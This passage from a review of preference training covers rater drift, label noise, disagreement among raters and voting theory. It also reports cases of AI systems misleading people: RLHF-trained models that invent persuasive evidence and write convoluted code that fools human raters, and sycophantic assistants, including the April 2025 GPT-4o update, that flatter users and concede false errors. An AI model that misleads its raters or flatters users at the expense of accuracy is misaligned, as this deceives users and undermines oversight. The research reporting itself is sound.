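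Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids part of this problem. Both advantages are measured against the learner's usual performance, V(s), so subtracting one from the other cancels V(s) and leaves only the difference between the two actions. The 2019 summary project got the same benefit when it replaced its drifting scores out of 10 with comparisons. The cancellation fails if the rater starts to care about different things.

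### Why a rater's standard may change

Raters' standards can change because the learner improves, and the dog experiment is direct evidence of this, at least when people give numerical feedback. Standards may also change because raters work out what they want only as they go along, because they become tired or upset, or because their instructions or the opinions around them change. The evidence for these other causes is uneven, and much of it comes from outside preference training.

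In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine professionals who work with language models to build automatic checks for a model's output, and watched their criteria form during the session. In the standard task, the model had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet, describe each one, and leave out hashtags. Participants marked individual outputs good or bad while the software generated possible checks.

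Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those that listed mostly proper nouns. Another became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, and they discover those criteria by grading.

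The evidence is direct but small. Participants spent at most 40 minutes on the task and invented their own standards, while paid raters usually receive instructions. Instructions can't cover every case, though, as the raters who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 had shown. One participant said they had twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades. Those two grades would have passed a consistency check, even though they no longer matched the participant's opinion.

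The clearest evidence on tiredness comes from other labeling work. CIFAR-10H contains about 500,000 human labels for small photographs, with each worker labeling 200 images in a row. The images have known answers, so researchers can track each worker's accuracy over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports average accuracy of 94.9%, but finds that some workers changed considerably within a session. One improved over the first images, was almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose such workers as realistic examples of drift, so the cases show that drift happens but not how common it is.

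*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project in which three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. The students also got faster, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high.

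The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches took longer, partly because the end of term was approaching, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from the effects of fatigue and exam pressure. The students could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may have been sitting together, given their near-perfect agreement on tweets they labeled within the same minute.

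Distress is a more speculative cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge and validate a person's feelings. Strain has been documented among workers who moderate violent or abusive material, some of whom may also rank chatbot answers. Ranking itself can involve prompts about abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that distress changed anyone's preference labels, but they propose a plan for testing the hypothesis.

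The plan includes predictions that could prove false. If distress affects raters' judgments, their preference for validating answers should grow as they see more disturbing material, and it should affect their ratings on emotional prompts much more than on factual ones. Only AI companies and their contractors hold the records needed to test the first prediction. The proposed public study would measure the style of three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the style measures work, but not whether distressed raters caused the style.

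Opinions and instructions certainly change, and a new instruction is meant to change the labels, but nobody seems to have directly measured either effect in preference data. The 2020 summary project found that its raters' standards stayed roughly constant. However, they were one closely supervised group doing one task, so the result is weak evidence about judgments on politics or manners over several years.

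### Why more labels do not cure drift

A rater may give a different answer on a second occasion without having changed their standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The preferences they had first described as slight were especially unreliable, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. Some of the reversals may have been nearly random rather than shifts in a consistent direction.

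If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, more labels reduce their effect. If two answers are equally good and raters choose between them at random, the share who pick answer A will typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 50% with 100 labels, and within about half a point with 10,000. Random mistakes also make real differences look smaller, though the better answer still scores higher. For example, a true score gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning. If raters reverse one label in ten, A wins about 68% of the time and the fitted gap falls to 0.78.

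A lasting change in raters' standards, by contrast, can cancel out their preferences in the data. Suppose raters at first see a gap of +1 between answers A and B and later see a gap of −1, and half the labels come from each period. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 73% of the early comparisons and 27% of the later ones. Overall it wins half, so the reward model fits a gap of zero, even though raters had a clear preference in each period. Doubling the number of labels in both periods makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

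Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a subtler case with invented numbers. A fifth of the labels come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of answer. This moves an even split to 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. Noise would hide the change in 100 labels, but it is clear in 10,000, so a larger dataset helps the reward model learn the bias. Reinforcement learning can then magnify it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the favoured answer over the other rise by a factor of about 3.3.

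The bias remains even when raters work independently, as long as enough of them shift in the same direction. Raters in the same office may also have good and bad weeks together, which doesn't change the size of the bias but makes it harder to estimate. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is only 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

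Raters' inconsistency can also be more than random noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to research from the 1960s in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They argue that many raters have no settled view of what they are judging, especially when the question is about values. In data on whether prompts are harmful, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only been adding random noise, the averages should have moved much less. But removing raters also changes whose opinions the dataset contains, which may account for some of the movement.

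### Catching drift while labels come in

The simplest way to check whether a rater's standards change is to show them the same item twice, some time apart and without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, did this with 80 items. Two annotators judged whether sentences in research papers were annoying. One gave the same label both times for 61 of the repeated items and the other for 67, and the changes showed no clear trend in either direction.

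The second annotator had nevertheless become harsher. Their rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10% in another labeled on a different day, though the rate was flat within each batch. A rise of 4.4 points should change only three or four labels out of 80, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting moderate drift therefore requires paying annotators to relabel hundreds of items.

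Showing the items in random order limited the damage in that study. The harsher standard affected old and new papers alike, so comparisons between them remained fairly reliable. Preference training that collects labels in rounds can't randomise the order across rounds, because the answers from next month's policy don't exist yet. If raters become stricter while the policy is changing, a change in the labels could come from either. The 2020 summary team's comparisons with a fixed model avoided this ambiguity.

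Timestamps and rater identifiers let researchers look for drift afterwards. In the Setswana project, overall agreement was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, and only the dated records showed how far agreement had fallen. With identifiers as well, researchers can tell whether individual raters changed or different people joined the project. They can also check whether a sudden shift coincides with new instructions or a new model. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps, include rater identifiers less reliably, and usually don't record breaks, workload or what raters saw earlier in the day.

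### Giving old labels less weight

If the labels' dates are known, training can give more weight to recent ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds this weighting to DPO in a method called non-stationary DPO. Each label's contribution to training is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every time step between it and the newest label. In several of the paper's experiments, γ was 0.95 and the data covered 100 time steps, so a label 50 steps older than the newest counted for about 8% as much.

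Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters saw a gap of +1 for the first 80 steps and −1 for the last 20, with equal numbers of labels at each step. Ordinary training gives a fitted gap of +0.57, which has the sign of the raters' old preference. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the weight and the fitted gap is −0.27. The sign is now right, but the gap is still far from −1. A smaller γ would bring it closer, but would also make the estimate noisier because it would rely on fewer labels.

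Son and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they started with survey opinions from the United States and gradually blended them into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method predicted the final opinions correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other experiments, they labeled the earlier data with one reward model and the later data with another. Their method's advantage reached about 20% when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. The two methods performed about equally well when there was no drift or when the switch affected a smaller share of the labels.

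The experiments simulated all of this drift, and real raters' standards are unlikely to change on such a regular schedule. The method also treats the newest labels as the best guide to what people want. That is reasonable if the instructions have been updated or the raters have worked out their criteria, but if the raters are tired, their newest labels are the worst guide. In the Setswana project, discounting would have given the most weight to the batches with the lowest agreement.

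### Allowing for flipped labels

Another approach assumes that some labels are simply the wrong way round, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari with a fixed chance of error. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let that chance vary from one comparison to the next. If p is the probability that a rater's true preference matches the recorded choice and ε is the chance of a flip, the probability of seeing that choice is

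(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices likely under this formula. A second, much smaller model estimates ε from the two answers' lengths, the predictability of their text, and the gap between the policy's implied scores for them. When ε is 0, the method is the same as DPO. At 0.5, the label carries no information and has no effect. Above 0.5, training reverses the label.

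With 40% of labels artificially flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted the correct choice 71% of the time on the UltraFeedback dataset, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO, which is little better than guessing. Results were similar for Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, the test rather favoured the method, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a formula based on features of the answers and then trained a model of the same general type to find them.

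A tired rater does not fit this description well, because the chance of a mistake depends on the time of day and the person as well as on the text. A rater whose standard has changed does not fit it well either. If strained raters consistently choose soothing answers, their labels form a regular pattern that gives the model no evidence that any were flipped. Conversely, an unusual but sincere preference can look like a mistake.

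Xu and colleagues also ran their method on UltraFeedback without adding any flips. It predicted the preferred answer more accurately than DPO (73% to 68%), but the model it trained did not write better answers. That model's answers beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO. This experiment did not test the method on people's mistakes either, because the preferences in UltraFeedback come from an AI judge.

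## Answers with no agreed winner

The same chatbot answer can be the best one for some raters and the wrong one for others, even if nobody is tired and nobody's standards drift, whereas a game of Pong has the same winner whoever is watching. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training InstructGPT on the choices of about 40 contractors. Two of these raters chose the same answer 72.6% of the time, and two raters from a second group, who supplied no training labels, did so 77.3% of the time. Researchers on the 2020 summary project had agreed with one another about as often.

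### What 73% agreement can mean

An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Two raters who want the same thing will agree on 73% of comparisons if each independently picks the wrong answer 16% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but, in every pair, 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. The rate is also 73% if everyone agrees on about 46% of the pairs and people are evenly split on the rest. As with drift, more labels help only in the first case, where the disagreement comes from error.

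Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward model predicted the choices of raters whose labels it had not been trained on. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model was right 69.6% of the time for the new group, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels it had been trained on. The small drop is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular people. But the test does not measure disagreement within groups. If every group contained the same mix of people who like brief answers and people who like detailed ones, the model would predict a new group's choices nearly as well, however strongly those people disagreed.

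The raters also had a common target, because they were instructed to infer what the customer who wrote the prompt wanted. They might have agreed less often about which answer they wanted for themselves. But the three-day repeat test showed that people often reverse their own earlier choices, so much of the disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person. The InstructGPT figures can't be used to separate this inconsistency from real differences in preference.

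### Three consistent raters and no best answer

If raters want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyse preference training with the mathematics of voting, where majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose three raters each have a clear ranking of answers A, B and C:

| Contest | Rater 1 (A, then B, then C) | Rater 2 (B, then C, then A) | Rater 3 (C, then A, then B) | Result |
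|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Each of the three answers, A, B and C, wins one contest by two votes to one and loses the other. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it arises even though each rater is consistent. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split in each contest. Ten thousand raters in the same proportions would produce the same tie, and training would not change the starting model's odds among the three answers.

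The tie also depends on which pairs raters see. If nobody compares C with A, the formula scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, even though two thirds of the raters prefer C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that whenever Bradley–Terry cannot fit people's preferences exactly, the scores depend on how often the policy that supplied the answers produced each one.

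It is unclear how often this matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle somewhere in the preferences becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. The proof is not based on a count of cycles in real labels, and it does not establish that the cycles involve large majorities or answers that a chatbot is likely to give.

### How one score erases a minority

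A minority can lose out even when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of people want a direct answer to some question and 40% want a cautious one. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the direct answer 0.41 higher, which accurately reflects the 60/40 split. But if the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the ideal policy under reinforcement learning gives the direct answer 98% of the time.

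In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) consider two groups of equal size that prefer different answers. A small error in the reward model gives one group's answer a slightly higher score, and a strongly optimised policy then gives that answer almost every time. An accident in the data therefore leaves half the population dissatisfied.

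The answer that a majority prefers can also lose. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited labels and a score that can be set freely for each answer, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that an answer beats another one drawn at random from those that raters compare. This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

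Adding a clumsily worded copy of the cautious answer, which everyone likes less than the original, makes Bradley–Terry score the original about 0.3 above the direct answer, although 60% of people still prefer the direct one. The direct answer beats both cautious ones 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. The original cautious answer wins 40% of the time against the direct one but always beats its copy, so its average is 70%. Such near-duplicates are common because language models often produce the same few answers in different words.

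A rule based on average wins also tends to favour inoffensive answers over ones that many people love and many others dislike. Many projects take a majority vote among several raters before training, which hides how much the raters disagreed, since a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label.

Real reward models are more constrained than this ideal, because one network must score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features with learned weights, can rank an answer below one that every rater liked less.

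### When more choices produce the wrong winner

Some projects show raters more than two answers and ask for the best. The usual formula for such choices assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the ratio between two answers' chances of being chosen stays the same when another answer is added. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a program that guesses people's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes. Adding "feline" should not take votes from "dog", but a formula that rates the three words equally predicts a third for each.

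The same mistake can reverse the result of training. Suppose again that 60% of people want a direct answer, and that each rater sees two direct answers and one cautious one. The majority splits its votes between the two direct answers, so each gets 30% and the cautious one gets 40%. The fitted reward model scores the cautious answer 0.29 higher than either direct one. With one answer of each kind, it would have scored the direct answer 0.41 higher.

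Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a reward model built on a small version of Google's language model PaLM 2. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 to add information. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each training query contained one answer from each model, the reward model correctly predicted the choice in about 70% of new pairs. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated raters had picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats, but the reward model trained on four-answer queries tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

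A good starting model makes the reversal more likely because it fills the query with answers of the popular kind, which then compete with one another. In Xu and colleagues' simplified model, if queries contain four answers and the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind needs the support of about 66% of people to win, so it would lose with a 60% majority.

The experiment used one prompt and no human raters. This reversal does not affect reward models or DPO trained on pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, but Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its possible pairs. The 2019 summary project was more at risk of this reversal because it trained directly on choices among four summaries, but there is no sign that its result was reversed.

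### Looking for a policy that no rival beats

Several repairs keep the vote but change how training counts it. Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because it never has to give an answer a score of its own. They then look for the policy π with the best win rate against its toughest rival π′:

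max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

This is the *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two policies compete for raters' votes. In the three-rater example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A rival that always gives A ties when this policy gives A, wins two thirds of the votes when it gives B, and wins one third when it gives C, for an average of half. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C.

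The Nash policy also changes gradually with the population. In one example, three types of people have preferences that combine into a cycle. If the types make up 34%, 34% and 32% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers in those proportions. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same answer, and slight growth in the smallest group can change which answer that is.

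Munos and colleagues tried to approximate this on Reddit summaries by training a policy to win comparisons against a blend of itself and the starting model. With PaLM 2 as judge, their best version beat a standard preference-trained model 60% of the time, while a version that competed only against the starting model won 15%. They caution that the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the two approaches relied on different models of people's preferences.

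Swamy and colleagues use a simpler procedure called self-play preference optimisation. The policy makes several attempts, a judge compares them, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the others that it beats. In a test with three groups whose combined preferences formed a cycle, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture, while training on a reward model always settled on a single option. The tests covered small choice problems and simulated robots, but no language models. When the researchers reversed some labels at random, self-play did clearly worse than training on a reward model on some tasks, because it had no learned model to average out the errors. Self-play also lacks the fixed reward of an Atari game, since the reward for an attempt falls as the others improve.

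*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without training the policy. The method samples a set of answers, estimates which would win each pairing and calculates the equilibrium mixture. Sixteen answers require 120 pairings, compared with 16 scores from a reward model.

Practical versions of Nash methods can lose the feature that motivated them. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented one called Direct Nash Optimization. GPT-4o scores several answers from the policy and one of its own, and the policy then trains with DPO on pairs whose scores differ clearly. Three rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Tsai and colleagues note that the procedure does not inherit the theory's guarantees and that GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. Because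 each answer gets a single score, the pairs from one round of scoring can't form a cycle. The gain is therefore not evidence that Nash methods handle disagreement between people better.

Even an exact Nash policy does nothing for an outvoted minority. If 60% of people prefer a direct answer and 40% a cautious one, the equilibrium is to always give the direct answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which a group's influence matches its size, so the policy would give the cautious answer 40% of the time. But without information about which answer a user prefers, only 52% of people would get the kind they want, compared with 60% under majority rule.

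### Rewards for the spread, the group or the person

Developers can also record the disagreement in the reward model. Suppose one answer is worth 2 points to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer might reasonably prefer the answer that satisfies everyone moderately. A *distributional* reward model predicts a range of ratings for each answer instead of one number. It may predict an average and a variance, or a probability for each of several grades. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) includes both kinds.

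Ordinary preference labels reveal little about this spread. If two answers each win half their comparisons, people may be indifferent or evenly divided between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, while two per rater can be enough under certain assumptions. The time a rater takes to choose may also help show how strongly they feel. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that an earlier reward model that predicted an average and a variance performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. That paper adds rough quality grades to the comparisons to determine the spread, which requires collecting another kind of label.

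Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or one for each person. Few people provide enough labels for a model of their own, so personal models usually share components. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), rater n's reward for an answer is

r_n = w_n1 v_1 + w_n2 v_2 + … + w_nK v_K

where v_1 to v_K are scores that all raters share and the weights w belong to rater n. One shared score might come to reflect brevity and another detail, so a few comparisons could be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

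Such methods often require a record of which rater gave each label, so they are hard to use with anonymous data. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) infer the main directions of disagreement without that record, but they tested their method on control tasks, not text.

In the example of direct and cautious answers, a personal model could in principle satisfy everyone, but it has to identify what a user wants more than 60% of the time to do better than giving everyone the majority's answer. Personalisation can also reinforce what people already believe, and it offers little help when an answer affects someone other than the person asking. For example, letting each user decide whether a chatbot should help with a harmful request isn't a compromise between users who disagree about it.

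### Is one averaged score good enough?

Defenders of the standard method can reply that these failures are mostly theoretical and that one averaged score works well in practice. The InstructGPT results support this view, since raters who had supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. Halpern and colleagues criticize the single score but accept that it has succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree. Most people want a correct summary or a program that runs, and Nash or distributional methods have yet to show a clear advantage on such tasks.

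The evidence from 2026 is less favourable when the right answer depends on the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and leading models struggled. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines questions in a Malaysian setting, where people's religion, language, region and reading of history can lead them to accept different answers. It finds that choosing a single winner can hide other answers that also have support. The study did not train a reward model, so it does not measure how much a finished chatbot would lose.

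The reply therefore seems right for tasks with a shared standard and weak for questions of taste or values. Such questions are fairly common. Of the prompts that InstructGPT's raters labeled, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, although many of those probably had answers that nearly everyone would call bad.

The usual evaluations would not reveal the problem, because a win rate is also an average over raters. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. That figure could mean that every rater preferred GPT-3 15% of the time, or that 15% of raters preferred it every time. To tell these apart, developers have to record who made each choice and report results for each rater.

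## Misled raters and the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025

A Pong emulator awards points by fixed rules that the agent can't change, but a chatbot's reward starts with a person reading its answer. Text that convinces the reader that a wrong answer is right therefore also raises the score. New labels can correct an error in the reward model, but they don't fix this problem because the raters themselves are misled, as with the robot hand that only appeared to hold its object.

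### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and it had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test for the problem, 34 on average.

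The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human labels for programming, so they wrote a rule that imitated raters. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests. The rule matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

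Human raters then judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced native English speakers hired online. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The ten raters for the programming task were engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

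| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

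Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, so the increase was not due to a few gullible raters. The raters had not stopped trying either. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

On reading questions, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing evidence. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3%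 of the official tests, but its layout made the mistake easy to find.

The policy had never seen the raters' tests, but it had learned to pass easy ones, which are the kind raters write when they have ten minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The weak reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

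*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar combination of high ratings and misleading language. After preference training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers. On a benchmark called Marketplace, its answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) than before the training.

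### Was the training realistic?

The strongest criticism of the experiment concerns its training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the policy usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the policy could learn almost nothing except persuasive writing. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

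Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the models failed to improve, but it may not fully explain why they became misleading.

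The critics had the computing budget to rerun only this setting, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

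*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that shortened inputs are common where computing power is limited, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a rater who has no time to read it. The second point fairly describes many rating jobs. But their original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention that the inputs were shortened or that the reward model lacked the passage.

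The human measurements are still valid, because people did accept more wrong answers from these models. But it is now unclear how often a well-built training process would produce such models. The corrected run suggests that when the policy and the reward model both have access to the evidence, giving correct answers may be the easier way to earn reward. Preference training is riskier on questions where nobody involved can check the answer.

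Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' time or skill, so their figures apply only to fairly capable people working for three or ten minutes. The raters also judged single answers right or wrong, whereas most preference labels compare two answers.

### Five days in April 2025

The critics accept that feedback has led to misleading behaviour in a real product, but they distinguish paid raters from users. The best-documented case involving users is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time.

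According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

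The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses aimed to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

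Adding a new signal can make a model favor praise even if the old signal doesn't change. In an invented example, the primary signal scores honest criticism of a user's business plan 1 point above praise, while the thumbs signal scores praise 2 points above criticism. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, criticism leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, praise leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. OpenAI's two explanations include neither the real weights nor the result of training without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

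Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally and had written guidelines against it, but had no release test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

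That user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The company was therefore checking the model with much the same kind of approval it had just started training on. Ziegler and colleagues had called a similar overlap perilous.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an opt-in early trial and fuller announcements of small updates. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the likely cause most directly, since a thumbs-up records one reaction to one answer. Neither document reports how well any of these changes worked.

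### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers had described sycophancy in chatbots well before this update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

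To see whether human labels encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

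The bias was much larger for some kinds of answer. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers agreeing with each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher almost half the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's belief, so a dislike of being contradicted can't explain why they sometimes chose the false answer.

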